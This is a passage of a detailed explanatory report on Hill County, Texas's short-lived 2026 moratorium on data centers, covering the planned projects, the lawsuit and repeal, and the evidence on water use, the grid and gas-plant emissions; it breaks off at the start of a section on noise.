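# The 2026 data center moratorium in Hill County, Texas

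## Hill County, its government and the arrival of data centers

Hill County is a rural county in central Texas, about 55 miles south of Fort Worth. In May 2026 its elected commissioners voted to halt the construction of new data centers, which are large buildings full of computers, on land outside the county's towns for up to a year. It appeared to be the first moratorium of its kind by a Texas county, according to The Texas Tribune, a nonprofit news organization. It lasted 23 days. The main events fit into five dates:

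- May 12, 2026: The commissioners court, the county's governing body, adopted the moratorium by three votes to two. The county attorney had just told its members that he expected a lawsuit, as a local newspaper reported in The Lakelander's *Hill County passes first data center moratorium* (2026).
- May 27: RCM Hill, LLC, a developer with plans for a very large data center near the town of Hillsboro, sued the county in federal court. It wanted $100 million in damages, as Taylor Goldenstein reported for the Tribune.
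- June 4: The court repealed the moratorium unanimously and adopted a review policy instead. Developers would have to tell the county about a project's expected water use, traffic, noise and economic effects, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026).
- June 30: The court adopted a revised version of that policy.
- July: RCM Hill withdrew its suit, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 for the company's attorney fees, according to KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*.

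### The county

Hill County has 959 square miles of land, most of it open prairie with rich soil. Interstate 35, which connects Dallas and Fort Worth to Waco, Austin and San Antonio, runs through the middle. About 39,500 people lived in the county in 2025, making it the 81st-largest in Texas by population, according to USAFacts' *How many people live in Hill County, TX?*. Around 8,500 residents live in Hillsboro, the county seat. More than three quarters of the county's residents live in areas the census counts as rural.

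Hill County has fewer people than it did in 1910, when its population was 46,760. The population had fallen by more than half by 1970 but has grown since, including by about 10% between 2020 and 2025. The county is firmly Republican, and Donald Trump won about 82% of the vote there in 2024.

Around 1900 Hill County grew more cotton than any other Texas county but one, and agriculture is still its leading industry, ahead of light industry and retail, according to Texas A&M AgriLife Extension Service's *Hill County*. *Economic Contribution of Production Agriculture in Texas Counties* (Hanselka, McCorkle and colleagues, 2024) puts the county's farm receipts for 2023 at about $161 million, including crop insurance and government payments. Feed corn brought in $52 million, beef cattle $51 million and cotton about $5 million. The paper estimates that farming supported about 2,740 full-time and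 part-time jobs, including jobs at farm suppliers and at the shops where farm families spend their money.

Retail employed the most people of the sectors listed in the 2024 figures in *Hill County*, a profile by the regional planning body, the Heart of Texas Council of Governments. It had 1,806 of the 11,285 people employed in the county, followed by schools and other educational services with 1,701. The profile also promotes Hillsboro as a manufacturing town and gives a median household income of about $61,500.

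The $161 million that the county's farms and ranches took in that year comes to about $260 for every acre of land in the county, before expenses. The data center developer RCM Hill, in its *Plaintiff’s Original Complaint* (2026), put the average price in its contracts to buy land at roughly $100,000 an acre. The comparison is crude, since not every acre is farmed and a land sale brings in money only once. For its 800-odd acres, the company had agreed to pay about half of what all the county's farms and ranches took in that year.

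### The commissioners court and its powers

Every Texas county has a commissioners court, which is mainly an administrative body despite its name. It runs the county's general business and oversees its finances. Its five members serve four-year terms. Voters across the county elect the county judge, who presides and also votes. Each of four precincts of roughly equal population elects one commissioner, according to Hill County's *Commissioners' Court*.

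In 2026 the county judge was Shane Brassell. He is an Army veteran of the Iraq War who served ten years as a justice of the peace and briefly as captain of the county jail before becoming judge in 2025, according to the Hillsboro Chamber of Commerce's *Hill County Judge Shane Brassell*. The commissioners were Jim Holcomb (Precinct 1), Larry Crumpton (Precinct 2), Scotty Hawkins (Precinct 3) and Martin Lake (Precinct 4). Brassell, Holcomb and Crumpton voted for the moratorium, and Hawkins and Lake voted against it. The county attorney, David Holmes, advises the court but has no vote.

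Texas counties typically have no power to block development, Goldenstein notes. The state constitution makes them agents of the state, and they can act only in areas the Legislature has spelled out, according to Jack County's *Commissioners Court*. Cities have more power. Above all, they can zone, which means dividing their territory into districts and deciding what kinds of building may go in each. A city can use zoning to keep a warehouse or a data center out of a residential neighborhood.

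This matters most on unincorporated land, outside any city's limits. There the county is the only general local government, and it has no zoning map to apply when a developer proposes a project. Robert Paterson, who teaches land use planning at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the state has always treated counties as "rural toddlers that can't be trusted with full powers."

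Hill County's *County Information* lists subdivision rules, which govern how an owner may split land into lots and took effect in their current form in March 2025. It also lists rules for game rooms and a tax on hotel stays. But a state agency decides many of the matters that worry people about a large industrial site. For example, a developer who wants to build a gas power plant beside a data center needs an air permit from the state. The central legal question in the dispute was whether a county has the power to halt construction temporarily. In Paterson's view, Texas had no good test case to settle that question in May 2026.

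### Data centers and megawatts

A data center houses servers (computers that store data and run programs for other computers), storage drives and the equipment that connects them. Martinez (2026) explains in *What you need to know about data centers in Texas* that email, streaming video, bank transactions and cloud files all depend on data centers. So they are not new, and most of the ones already running in Texas have little to do with AI.

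AI has increased the demand for computing and, with it, the size of data centers. A server that holds someone's photographs mostly stores them and sends them back on request, but the servers behind an AI assistant have to compute a new answer to each question, for many people at once. Developers have responded by building sites that hold thousands of servers each. The Tribune calls these sites "hyperscalers," though the word more often means the companies that run them, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The servers run day and night and turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which some cooling systems use a lot of water to remove.

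Developers usually give the size of a data center in megawatts. A megawatt is one million watts, and it measures how fast a site draws electricity at a given moment, much as gallons per minute measure the flow through a pipe. For a sense of scale, The Texas Tribune equates 3,000 megawatts with the needs of about 3 million homes, so one megawatt is roughly 1,000 homes. RCM Hill's project would draw up to 1,235 megawatts. By that yardstick it would need as much power as 1.2 million homes, in a county that had fewer than 14,000 households at the last census. (The yardstick reflects average use. On a hot Texas afternoon, with every air conditioner running, a megawatt covers far fewer homes.)

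### Why developers look to rural land

Data centers in Texas used to cluster along Interstate 35 between Dallas-Fort Worth and San Antonio. Ning Lin, chief economist at the University of Texas at Austin's Center for Energy Economics, says in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *‘It will forever change who we are’* (2026) that developers built there because they could easily connect to the power grid, fiber-optic cables were close by, and the cities supplied skilled workers.

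Lin now sees "a shift of strategy." Bigger data centers need bigger tracts of land, which rural areas have. Companies that once wanted to be near good connections now go where there are resources such as natural gas, and build the connections themselves. Gas appeals to developers because they can burn it in an on-site power plant and rely less on the grid. Lin adds that rural sites are often unincorporated, so projects face fewer rules and can start running sooner.

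Hill County lies on the I-35 corridor and has a great deal of open farmland within about an hour of Dallas and Fort Worth. Nobody seems to have measured which of the county's attractions mattered most to data center developers. The Texas Tribune lists cheap land, available power, fiber lines and the lack of local restrictions as the attractions of Hood County, a similar rural county nearby with eight proposed data centers. The Bureau of Economic Geology, a research unit at the University of Texas at Austin, attributes the whole state's appeal to ample land, business-friendly policies, and more electricity from gas, wind and solar than any other state produces.

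Commissioner Holcomb emphasized the state's light regulation, saying at the May 12 meeting that data center companies had found "a sweet spot in a state that has limited regulations." He was arguing for a moratorium at the time, which may have influenced his emphasis, but Lin, who was not trying to win a vote, also includes light regulation among the reasons.

### How many are planned

In the best public count, Tribune reporters had found 335 existing data centers in Texas by June 2026, and *A data center boom is coming to Texas. See where they’re going* (Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford, 2026) identified at least 248 more in planning. Nearly half of the planned data centers would be on unincorporated land, which counties govern, compared with only 12% of the existing ones. That is about 40 existing data centers on unincorporated land, and perhaps another 120 if developers build everything they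 have proposed.

By September, *Search Texas data centers by location* (Essig, Mahajan and Ford, 2026) listed at least 596 operating and planned data centers, 14 more than in June.

These are estimates, and other counts differ. The Star-Telegram, relying on a Pew review of one commercial database, reported 296 existing sites in Texas and more than 170 planned. The Tribune started from two such databases and added sites that its reporters and readers had found, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Essig and colleagues warn that their list may contain some duplicates but think it is too short overall.

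Their reason is the line of projects waiting for electricity. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas, or ERCOT, runs the grid that serves most of the state, and anyone who wants to draw a very large amount of power from it must submit a request. Foxhall and colleagues found in ERCOT's records that it received 24 such requests in one year and 519 over the next two. As of May 2026, requests from large projects totaled 438,595 megawatts, about five times the most the Texas grid has ever supplied at one moment. Data centers accounted for about 90% of that total. By September, ERCOT was reporting nearly 2,000 projects in line, about 90% of them data centers, though it is unclear whether this figure and the 519 measure the same thing.

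Some of the requests are speculative, and ERCOT says many of the projects will not be built. "The projections are insane," Dominic Boyer, an anthropologist at Rice University who studies energy politics, told the Tribune. The requests are better evidence of how many developers were looking for sites than of how many data centers Texas will have.

Planned data centers are even harder to count in a single county, because developers don't have to tell the county what they are planning. Residents of Abbott, a small town south of Hillsboro, objected to one proposed data center at the commissioners court as early as September 9, 2025, according to a news item that ran alongside The Lakelander's *Hill County elections administrator terminated days before early voting*. Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) reports that several more builders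 approached the county in the weeks before the May 2026 vote. Brassell knew of at least eight projects by then, mostly from hearing which farmers had sold their land. He said he grasped the full extent only after the moratorium appeared on the court's public agenda, when companies he hadn't known about began calling to oppose it.

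## The data center projects planned in the county

### Where the figure of eight comes from

County Judge Shane Brassell told The Texas Tribune (2026) around the time of the May 12 vote that eight data centers were planned in the county. The number is his own tally, based on word of mouth about land sales because there were no filings to count. No public list of the eight projects seems to exist.

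A count like that can miss projects, since some sellers keep quiet, and it can count one project several times. RCM Hill signed contracts with four landowners for a single data center, and the county judge could easily have heard four separate rumors about it. Brassell had given eight as a minimum, but three days after the vote, Lee (2026) gave it as a maximum in *Texas county passes 1-year data center construction ban*, writing of "as many as eight" data centers, many of which could have their own power plants.

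At a commissioners court meeting on February 10, 2026, a resident asked about rumors of other data centers in the county. Brassell said the Nexus project near Hubbard was the only active one he knew of, according to The Lakelander. He had heard of one other proposal, in the Abbott area, but the company had not been in touch since an initial meeting. Three months later, he knew of at least eight projects.

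The increase came partly from new interest, as several builders approached the county that spring, and partly from the county learning of projects already under way. By February, RCM Hill had contracts for all the land it wanted for Project Aquila, its planned 1,235 MW data center. A third company, Provident, had held a contract for about 300 acres in Hillsboro for 17 months. Brassell mentioned neither by name. He may have left out Provident because its project was a matter for the city, and Aquila may have been the Abbott proposal.

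RCM Hill's account suggests that the county may have known about its data center. In its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint*, the company states that it asked the commissioners court whether the data center needed county approval, and that Brassell signed a letter in reply. According to the passage it quotes from the letter, Hill County has no zoning plan and requires no building permit, only a permit for septic systems. The passage doesn't mention data centers, so Brassell could have signed the letter without realizing that it concerned a site that would use as much power as a large city.

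More developers came forward once the moratorium was on the court's agenda. Commissioner Jim Holcomb said many of them called him the night before the vote, as late as 10 p.m., to ask him to vote no. Others sent representatives who argued at the meeting that their projects would bring money for schools and roads. After the vote, Abbott Land Holdings asked the county for a waiver. Brassell said in June that the county had found "a couple projects" it hadn't known about and that developers were still getting in touch (Lee, 2026, *Texas county lifts data center ban after lawsuit*). The callers' names are not public, so it is unclear how many of them were behind projects Brassell had already counted.

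### The projects on record

Six proposals have left enough of a public trace to describe, though some of them may be the same project.

| Project | Site | Acres | Power | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus | Just outside Hubbard | 2,000 to 3,000 | 1,600 MW gas plant on site | Under construction; first building due October 2027 |
| Provident | North Hillsboro, inside the city limits | About 300 | Unknown | Company has withdrawn (reported November 2026) |
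| Project Aquila (RCM Hill) | Unincorporated land near Hillsboro | More than 800 | 1,235 MW | Land under contract in May 2026; progress since the July settlement unknown |
| Abbott proposal of 2025 (developer unknown) | Outside Abbott | More than 500 | Unknown | Developer out of touch with the county as of February 2026 |
| Abbott Land Holdings | Near county road HCR 3106 | 270 | Unknown | Asked for a waiver before June 4, 2026; nothing known since |
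| Unnamed company | Outside the Hillsboro city limits | Unknown | Unknown | Looking at a specific property in November 2026 |

The five sites with a known acreage cover at most about 4,900 acres, less than 1% of the county's land. Nexus's plant and Aquila's planned demand together come to about 2,800 MW, a large amount for a county of this size. By the Tribune's estimate, that equals the average needs of about 2.8 million homes.

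### Nexus, near Hubbard

Nexus is the furthest along of the six projects and the only one known to be under construction. The site is between Highway 171 and County Road 3369, just outside Hubbard, a small city about 70 miles south of Dallas. The developer, Nexus Data Centers, is based in The Woodlands, near Houston, and this is its first campus.

Nexus announced the project in November 2025, and about 250 people came to a town hall that month. Site preparation also began that month, according to The Lakelander. In a December press release, *Nexus Partners With Transition Equity Partners*, the company confirmed that construction had started. Work on the first building began on January 6, 2026, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026). The page lists a registration date of June 11, five months after work began.

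The company told the county in February that it planned four buildings of 400,000 square feet each. The first is now planned at 491,378 square feet, with an estimated cost of $400 million and a completion date of October 29, 2027. The second is expected to have the same size and cost and to be finished in January 2028, according to *Nexus* in the industry directory Baxtel. The project tracker Cleanview lists a fourth building of the same size, with a capacity of 400 MW, for 2029. Four buildings at 400 MW each would need 1,600 MW, which is the reported capacity of the gas plant Nexus plans for the site.

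It is less clear how much land Nexus has. Brassell said the company first told the county it had bought 400 acres and later said about 3,000, according to KXXV's *Nexus Data Center withdraws tax break agreement*. The Lakelander put the site at about 2,000 acres in both February and May. By August the figure was 2,900 acres, according to Dina (2026) in *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center*. Nexus may have kept buying land or disclosed its holdings in stages.

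Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, will be the main tenant, a person familiar with the project told Bloomberg. In late July, Nexus was close to securing about $15 billion in loans, according to *Google is backstopping a $15 billion loan* (Tolomia, 2026). Google agreed to guarantee Anthropic's obligations under four data center leases and the contracts to buy power from the gas plant. In return, Google expected to receive about 20% of the data center and power project. Anthropic plans to fill the buildings with chips that Google developed with Broadcom, and has arranged to pay for them separately.

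By August 20 the financing had grown to roughly $16 billion. This included a loan of about $1.3 billion, led by the investment firm Eagle Point, that would be repaid only after the safer debt. Eagle Point said its loan completed the funding for the first phase and allowed Nexus to make a final investment decision, a firm commitment to build. The $400 million per building in the state record is far smaller and probably leaves out the power plant and most of the equipment.

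Nexus describes the electricity it generates as "behind-the-meter," meaning the plant supplies the campus directly and the campus doesn't have to rely on the grid. This helps Nexus build faster because it doesn't have to wait for ERCOT, the grid operator, to decide how much power it may draw.

The plant needs a state air permit, and accounts conflict on whether it has one. Nexus said in February that it had received its permits from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state's environmental agency. Baxtel describes the air permit as still pending. Both could be right if the plant needs more than one permit or if Nexus enlarged its plans, but this is unclear from the public accounts.

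Nexus also asked the county for a tax abatement, which would have exempted some of the project's value from property tax for some years, but it dropped the request in April 2026 and kept building. The moratorium did not apply to the project because construction had already begun.

### Provident and the City of Hillsboro

Provident Data Centers, part of a Dallas real estate company, planned a campus of up to 12 buildings in north Hillsboro. It was the project most in the news when the commissioners voted, and the Tribune's report on the moratorium opened with local worries about it. The land is off US 81, inside the city limits, according to Baxtel's *Provident*, so the moratorium, which covered only unincorporated land, could not have stopped the project.

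The city had much more control over its project than the county had over any of the others. The Hillsboro Economic Development Corporation (EDC), which works with the city to attract employers, owned the land. The city controlled the zoning and would have to supply much of the water. The City of Hillsboro's *Hillsboro Provident Data Center Project* gives a detailed timeline.

The EDC originally wanted warehouses, and from 2022 it worked with a group of neighboring landowners to market their combined land for distribution and logistics. It spent about a year with one prospect before the deal collapsed. In April 2024 a developer named Brian Glaser texted the city manager, Megan Henderson, about building homes on 1,000 acres. Henderson replied that there was probably not enough water. Glaser then mentioned a partner who might be interested in a development that included a data center, and by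 that summer he was negotiating with the EDC on Provident's behalf.

In September 2024, the EDC agreed to sell its roughly 300 acres to Provident. The zoning already allowed heavy industry. The contract ran through November 2026 to give Provident time to study the site and look for water and power, and Provident could extend it with monthly payments.

Provident presented the project to the Hillsboro City Council at an open meeting on March 4, 2025, more than a year before the county's vote. The council unanimously gave conditional consent to a municipal management district, a special district that could pay for the roads, pipes and other infrastructure a data center would need. Henderson told the council that it was not approving the data center itself. The city would negotiate that later in a development agreement, and without an agreement the project would not go ahead.

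Water was the main subject of the talks. In mid-2025 Provident's engineers estimated that 12 buildings with water-based cooling would use 350 million gallons a year, or about 960,000 gallons a day. Henderson consulted the city's engineers and replied that this was an impossible amount for Hillsboro. Provident's side answered that data center designs vary enormously and that it could choose one to suit the supply. By the end of August the two sides had ruled out water-based cooling and were discussing air cooling, with an upper limit of 175 million gallons a year.

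The city's engineers next had to study where the water would come from. Henderson sent Provident a proposal for the study in November 2025, but Provident didn't approve it until June 10, 2026. The timeline doesn't explain the delay. In the meantime, the project became a public controversy. The city held a public hearing on April 28, announced in the City of Hillsboro's *Community Forum* (2026), and residents raised concerns about water, power, traffic and noise.

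The city was becoming more cautious by then. It planned to consider a separate zoning category for data centers, send officials to visit some, and collect concerns for Provident to answer. Belefanti (2026) reported in *Hillsboro Economic Development Corp. provides data center update* that in late July the EDC was also looking to amend local ordinances in response to data center development.

The city announced in August 2026 that Provident no longer had the land under contract, and on November 17 Belefanti (2026) reported in *Proposed Provident data center pulls out of Hillsboro deal* that the project had pulled out of its agreement to come to Hillsboro. It is unclear why, or what happened between the two dates. The contract apparently did not expire, since it had about three months left in August. Water is the obvious explanation, given how much of the negotiation it took up, but Provident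 had agreed to the water study only two months earlier. A lack of power, the prospect of new zoning rules, local opposition or a better site elsewhere could also explain the decision.

### Project Aquila

RCM Hill finds land suitable for data centers and prepares the sites, including their power supply, but does not run data centers itself. The company states in its complaint that it had attracted "significant interest" from possible tenants and developers before the moratorium, but it doesn't name a tenant. It had spent nearly $1 million over 16 months on land contracts and studies. Aquila was therefore at a much earlier stage than Nexus, though the two are similar in scale.

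The site consists of four adjoining parcels, which RCM Hill had contracted to buy but did not yet own. It lies outside every city and outside the surrounding land where Texas cities have limited powers. Unlike Nexus, RCM Hill planned to connect to the grid, through a local utility, Hilco Electric Cooperative. By May 2026 it had qualified for ERCOT's joint study of large projects. The company had also commissioned studies of gas supply and power generation, so it may have been considering a power plant as well.

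RCM Hill dropped its lawsuit in July. It is unclear whether the company has since bought the land, found a tenant or kept its place in ERCOT's study.

### Abbott and the newest proposal

The Lakelander reported that Abbott residents went to the commissioners court in September 2025 to object to a proposed data center site in the countryside outside the town. One of them, John Gerik, told the court that a real estate broker was in serious negotiations with three of his neighbors. The proposal covered more than 500 acres and would surround his seven acres on three sides. Neighbors, attorneys and county officials had told him that nobody could stop it. He warned that the county could become "one big industrial park."

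Another resident, John Blaha, had refused to sell his land and knew of two other owners who had turned down "staggering amounts of money." The site's boundaries were evidently still changing. The project is probably the Abbott proposal whose developer, Brassell said in February, had not contacted the county since their first meeting.

Abbott Land Holdings, LLC asked for a waiver from the moratorium for a 270-acre project near county road HCR 3106, The Lakelander reported. The request was on the agenda for June 4, but the court repealed the moratorium at that meeting, so the project no longer needed a waiver. The project may not be a data center, because the moratorium also covered power plants and battery energy storage systems.

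The newest proposal became public on November 18, the day after the news of Provident's withdrawal. KXXV's *New data center project being explored near Hillsboro* (2026) reported that a company was looking at a specific property outside the city limits. City officials stressed that the project was unrelated to Provident. The company's identity and the size of its project remain unclear.

### Whether some of these are the same project

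Nexus, Provident and Aquila are clearly three separate projects, but the 2025 Abbott proposal could have been an early version of Aquila. RCM Hill signed its land contracts between April 2025 and January 2026, and the negotiations near Abbott took place in the middle of that period. The site could have grown from three sellers and 500 acres in September to four sellers and 800 acres by January. Abbott is also a short drive south of Hillsboro.

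On the other hand, the Abbott developer had gone quiet by February, while RCM Hill was in touch with the county long enough to get a signed letter. This is weak evidence against a match, since the letter could have come out of the one meeting Brassell remembered. Settling the question would require a map of the Aquila site.

Abbott Land Holdings is probably not RCM Hill under another name. One company sued the county while the other asked it for a waiver, and the 270-acre site is about a third the size of Aquila. The 270-acre site could be a smaller version of the 2025 proposal, after several owners refused to sell, but the only real link between them is the name Abbott. The unnamed company near Hillsboro might be taking over the Aquila site, since RCM Hill prepares land for others to use, but only the general location suggests this.

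The six proposals probably amount to four to six separate projects. At most five of these date from before the May vote, so at least three of Brassell's eight are unidentified. If he left out Provident, as he did in February, at least four are unidentified.

### Data centers already in operation

No large data center appears to be running in Hill County yet. In February, Brassell knew of no active project besides Nexus, whose first building isn't due to be finished until October 2027. Brassell had only patchy knowledge of planned projects, but would have been much more likely to notice a large data center in operation than a land contract.

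One opponent, Linda Pauley, spoke in the spring of "the noise that this data center generates" and its effect on people living two miles away. She was predicting the effects of Nexus, which had no finished buildings. Residents did have experience with solar farms. One told the commissioners in May that solar panels had already reached one edge of their property and that a data center now threatened another. Residents could also see the construction at Hubbard, but they had to rely on reports from other places for the effects of a working data center.

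### Whether the moratorium drove projects away

After the repeal, Brassell defended the moratorium as useful. He told Lee that "a couple projects" run by people who were "maybe not the most honest" had left the county, and that other projects had come to light. He didn't name the ones that left.

None of the identifiable projects fits his description. Nexus kept building and raised billions of dollars. RCM Hill went to court to save its project, and Abbott Land Holdings asked for permission to proceed. The developer near Abbott had gone quiet by February, three months before the vote. Provident did leave, but the moratorium never applied to its land, and six days after the repeal it agreed to pursue the water study.

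Brassell may still be right about projects that never became public. At least three of his eight are unidentified, and a developer with little money invested could easily have moved on to another county. RCM Hill's complaint offers some support for this. The company states that talks with possible tenants stopped abruptly after the vote and that investors lost interest. It was seeking damages and had reason to stress the harm, but lenders would plausibly avoid a county that had just banned what they were being asked to fund.

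But Brassell spoke within days of the repeal, too early to know whether anyone who had left would come back. He said in the same interview that developers were still calling, and by November another company was looking at land outside Hillsboro. His other claim, that the moratorium brought hidden projects into the open, is better supported. The calls to Brassell and Holcomb came after the proposal went on the agenda, and Abbott Land Holdings had to describe its project to the county to request a waiver.

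## Water, electricity, noise, fire and tax revenue: the evidence on local effects

No large data center appears to be running in Hill County, so nobody can measure the effects of one there. FOX 4's *North Texas county among first to attempt moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that residents had already experienced problems with data centers operating in the county, but it didn't name the data centers. The evidence comes from developers' plans, state permits and data centers operating elsewhere.

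In an email to the station, Commissioner Jim Holcomb listed concerns about public health and safety, environmental damage, water use, fire safety, noise, light and the condition of local roads. Developers replied that their projects would bring money for schools and roads.

### Water

A data center's water use depends mostly on how it cools its computers. In evaporative cooling, fans blow air past warm water, and the water that evaporates carries the heat away. The operator must keep replacing that water, and needs the most on the hottest days, when households also use the most. In closed-loop cooling, the same liquid circulates in sealed pipes between the computers and outdoor radiators or chillers. A closed loop needs an initial fill and some topping up. It also tends to use more electricity than evaporative cooling, and the outdoor fans make noise.

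Texas developers often answer worries about water by promising closed-loop cooling. For example, Hofmann (2026) reports in *Beacon Point AI* that the company Hut 8 promised to use no municipal water at a large data center in Nueces County, on the Gulf Coast, during a serious drought there.

The choice of cooling method makes a large difference at a site as big as Project Aquila. Running at its full 1,235 MW all day, Aquila would use 29.64 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. Evaporating a liter of water removes about two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so removing all the heat by evaporation would take about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, or about 44 million liters (11.7 million gallons) a day.

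Two sets of plans from Hood County, about an hour southwest of Fort Worth, give much lower rates of water use. The plans for Fort Spunky, a proposed data center there, included requests for 100 MW from the grid and up to 20,000 gallons of water a day, according to The Texas Tribune. Ryan Hughes, whose company Sailfish is developing three others, told the Tribune they would use less than 50,000 gallons of groundwater a day combined. At full capacity, the three could draw 3,000 MW.

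| Basis for the estimate | Liters per kilowatt-hour | Gallons a day for a site like Aquila | Same use as this many households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporation removes all the heat | 1.5 | 11.7 million | 39,000 |
| Fort Spunky's plans | 0.0315 | 247,000 | 820 |
| Sailfish's plans for three sites | 0.0026 at most | 20,600 at most | 70 |

The household figures use the Tribune's yardstick of about 300 gallons per household per day. The first row overstates water use in winter because it assumes no cooling by outside air, but it leaves out the water that operators drain to prevent mineral buildup. The second assumes that 100 MW is Fort Spunky's whole load. None of the rows includes the water used to generate electricity for the data centers.

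The amount in the top row is about 12 times what Hillsboro's city manager called impossible for the Provident project, and would be nearly three times the combined use of all households in Hill County. Nobody could plausibly supply that much, so developers would have a hard time building a data center this large in the county without a closed loop. That makes it easier to believe those who say they will use one.

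The lower water-use figures for closed loops are less certain because they are developers' forecasts rather than meter readings, and they can change quickly. According to the minutes of a Hood County water board meeting, Sailfish's largest project would use 150,000 gallons a day, after using 95 million gallons to flush and fill its pipes over seven years of construction. Hughes later said the number given to the board was wrong. His lower figure also covers only groundwater, so it could leave out water from other sources.

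Hughes added that two nearby golf courses use more water per acre than his three projects would. He may be right, but the effect on an aquifer depends on total pumping, and a per-acre comparison favors a developer with thousands of acres, much of which would need no water.

Provident's talks with Hillsboro suggest that even air cooling can need a substantial water supply. The upper limit under discussion works out to about 480,000 gallons a day, 24 times Fort Spunky's maximum, though the project might have used much less.

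It is unclear which kind of cooling the developer intended for Aquila or where the water would come from. New users outside the towns often have to drill wells, which in this part of Texas mostly tap the Trinity Aquifer. The aquifer also supplies towns and farms. Abbott residents who opposed a data center in 2025 told the commissioners that their area was already short of water, according to The Lakelander's *Court hears opposition to data center* (2025).

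Nexus, the developer building near Hubbard, has given the most detail about its water supply, which it plans to draw mainly from rain. Jerry Schafer, its director of regulatory affairs, told a November 2025 town hall that studies showed the site would capture 2 billion gallons a year in retention ponds, The Lakelander reported. Nexus also has an agreement to take up to 100,000 gallons a day of treated wastewater from Hubbard. As a backup, it has a well approved by the Prairielands Groundwater Conservation District, which regulates local wells.

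The rainwater figure looks too high. Two billion gallons spread over the 2,000 acres that Nexus described would be about 37 inches deep, which is about as much rain as Waco or Fort Worth gets in an average year. The company would have to catch and keep nearly all the rain that fell on the site. If the site has grown to 2,900 acres, as a later report said, the company would need about 25 inches, which is still about two-thirds of an average year's rain and a larger share in a dry year.

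Nexus may need far less than 2 billion gallons. At Fort Spunky's rate, a 1,600 MW campus would use about 117 million gallons a year, and the wastewater alone could supply almost a third of that. The company also plans to use the data center's waste heat and equipment from AirJoule Technologies to extract water from the air, according to Data Center Map's *Nexus Hubbard Campus*. The main risk is that in a long drought, the ponds run low and Nexus turns to its backup well when its neighbors depend most on theirs.

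Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin estimated that data centers use less than 1% of Texas's water now and could use up to 9% by 2040, FOX 4 reported. Manufacturing uses 7%. The share in 2040 depends on how fast the industry grows and which fuels power it, since many power plants use water too.

A spokesperson for Governor Greg Abbott told The Texas Tribune that data centers "are required to bring their own water." It is unclear what rule the spokesperson meant. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Provident was negotiating for Hillsboro's water and that in 2025 Amarillo was considering selling some of its supply to a data center campus.

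### Electricity bills and the grid

A large data center can raise other people's electricity bills in two main ways. If demand grows faster than generating capacity, the wholesale price of electricity goes up for everyone. New data centers also need new high-voltage lines, and Texas spreads the cost of those lines across all of the grid's customers. But a large customer also helps pay for existing lines and plants, and if these have capacity to spare, that can lower the cost for everyone else.

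No one seems to have a good measurement yet of which effect has been larger for Texas households. The forecasts don't help much either. In spring 2026 ERCOT, the grid operator, projected that demand from data centers could grow from about 10,000 MW that year to about 235,000 MW by 2032, and that the grid's peak demand would quadruple. FOX 4 reported that the Public Utility Commission, which oversees ERCOT, found the forecast too high and sent it back.

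Aquila alone would draw 1,235 MW, about 1.4% of the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, at one site in a county with about 0.1% of the state's people. RCM Hill's planned connection through the local utility, Hilco, also involved Brazos Electric Power Cooperative, whose board approved building the equipment in January 2026.

Local customers would be most at risk if a utility built equipment for a data center that never opened, because they could end up paying for it. Utilities ask for money in advance partly to avoid this. RCM Hill states in its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* that it had prepaid $183,000 for a study of the connection and put down a $100,000 deposit with Hilco. Those sums are small compared with the cost of supplying 1,235 MW, though ERCOT's rules required a far larger deposit later.

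Nexus would avoid much of this by generating its own power. Its neighbors wouldn't have to share the cost of new lines to the site, and the campus wouldn't add to the demand on the grid. It would still burn gas that other power plants could have used, which could slightly affect electricity prices.

The Lakelander's *Citizens voice concerns about Nexus data center negotiations* (2026) reports that Jeff Mashburn, who told the commissioners he had worked on data centers for a large engineering firm, asked in February 2026 whether the Nexus plant would also connect to the grid and how a fault there could affect the wider system. His worry is reasonable, because a breakdown at a data center's own plant could suddenly move hundreds of megawatts of demand onto the grid if the site is also connected to it. Without that connection, the breakdown would affect only the data center.

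The governor's spokesperson said data centers must disconnect "if Texans don't have what they need," and a 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, lets utilities cut off large new customers in a grid emergency. The law helps prevent household blackouts during a heat wave or winter storm, but it doesn't address higher prices the rest of the year.

### Air pollution from gas plants

Generating power on site also moves the pollution there. Burning gas releases carbon dioxide, which affects the climate wherever it comes from, and smaller amounts of pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, fine particles and formaldehyde, which mostly affect people nearby.

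Permits for similar plants give some idea of the emissions. Misae Gas Power applied on December 23 to install 206 gas generators, totaling 519 MW, at a data center outside San Antonio. The state's environmental agency approved them 22 days later, according to Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026). The permit allows the plant to emit 133 tons of particles and 10 tons of formaldehyde a year.

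At the same rate per megawatt, Nexus's planned 1,600 MW plant would emit about 410 tons of particles and 31 tons of formaldehyde. The real figures could be quite different. Nexus plans to use both turbines and engines, according to Baxtel, and turbines generally emit less formaldehyde than engines. Plants also usually emit less than their permits allow.

A 2,409 MW plant that Beacon Data Centers wants to build south of San Angelo is a closer match in size for estimating greenhouse gas emissions. The plant and its data center could emit more than 9.7 million tons a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Company plans massive gas power plant for data center* (2026). At the same rate per megawatt, Nexus would emit about 6.4 million tons a year. Data Center Map lists the Nexus campus at only 600 MW, perhaps because it counts an early phase, and at that size Nexus would emit about 2.4 million tons.

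Many other companies are making the same choice. *Wave of 130 TX gas power plant projects*, by the environmental group Environmental Integrity Project, estimated that building all 130 proposed gas plants, not all of which are for data centers, would raise Texas's greenhouse gas emissions by 13% over their 2021 level. Pacifico, the company behind Fort Spunky, has a permit to emit up to 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year at a single site in West Texas, according to The Texas Tribune.

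Linda Pauley, a resident who opposed the Nexus project, told the commissioners about severe asthma and heart conditions. Fine particles make both worse. But total emissions in tons can't show whether people in Hubbard would get sick, because exposure at a given house depends on the wind, the height of the stacks and the distance. Nexus replied that the federal government would closely regulate its emissions. The best evidence would come from monitoring the air near the site before and after the plant starts up, so that residents could compare the readings.

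### Noise

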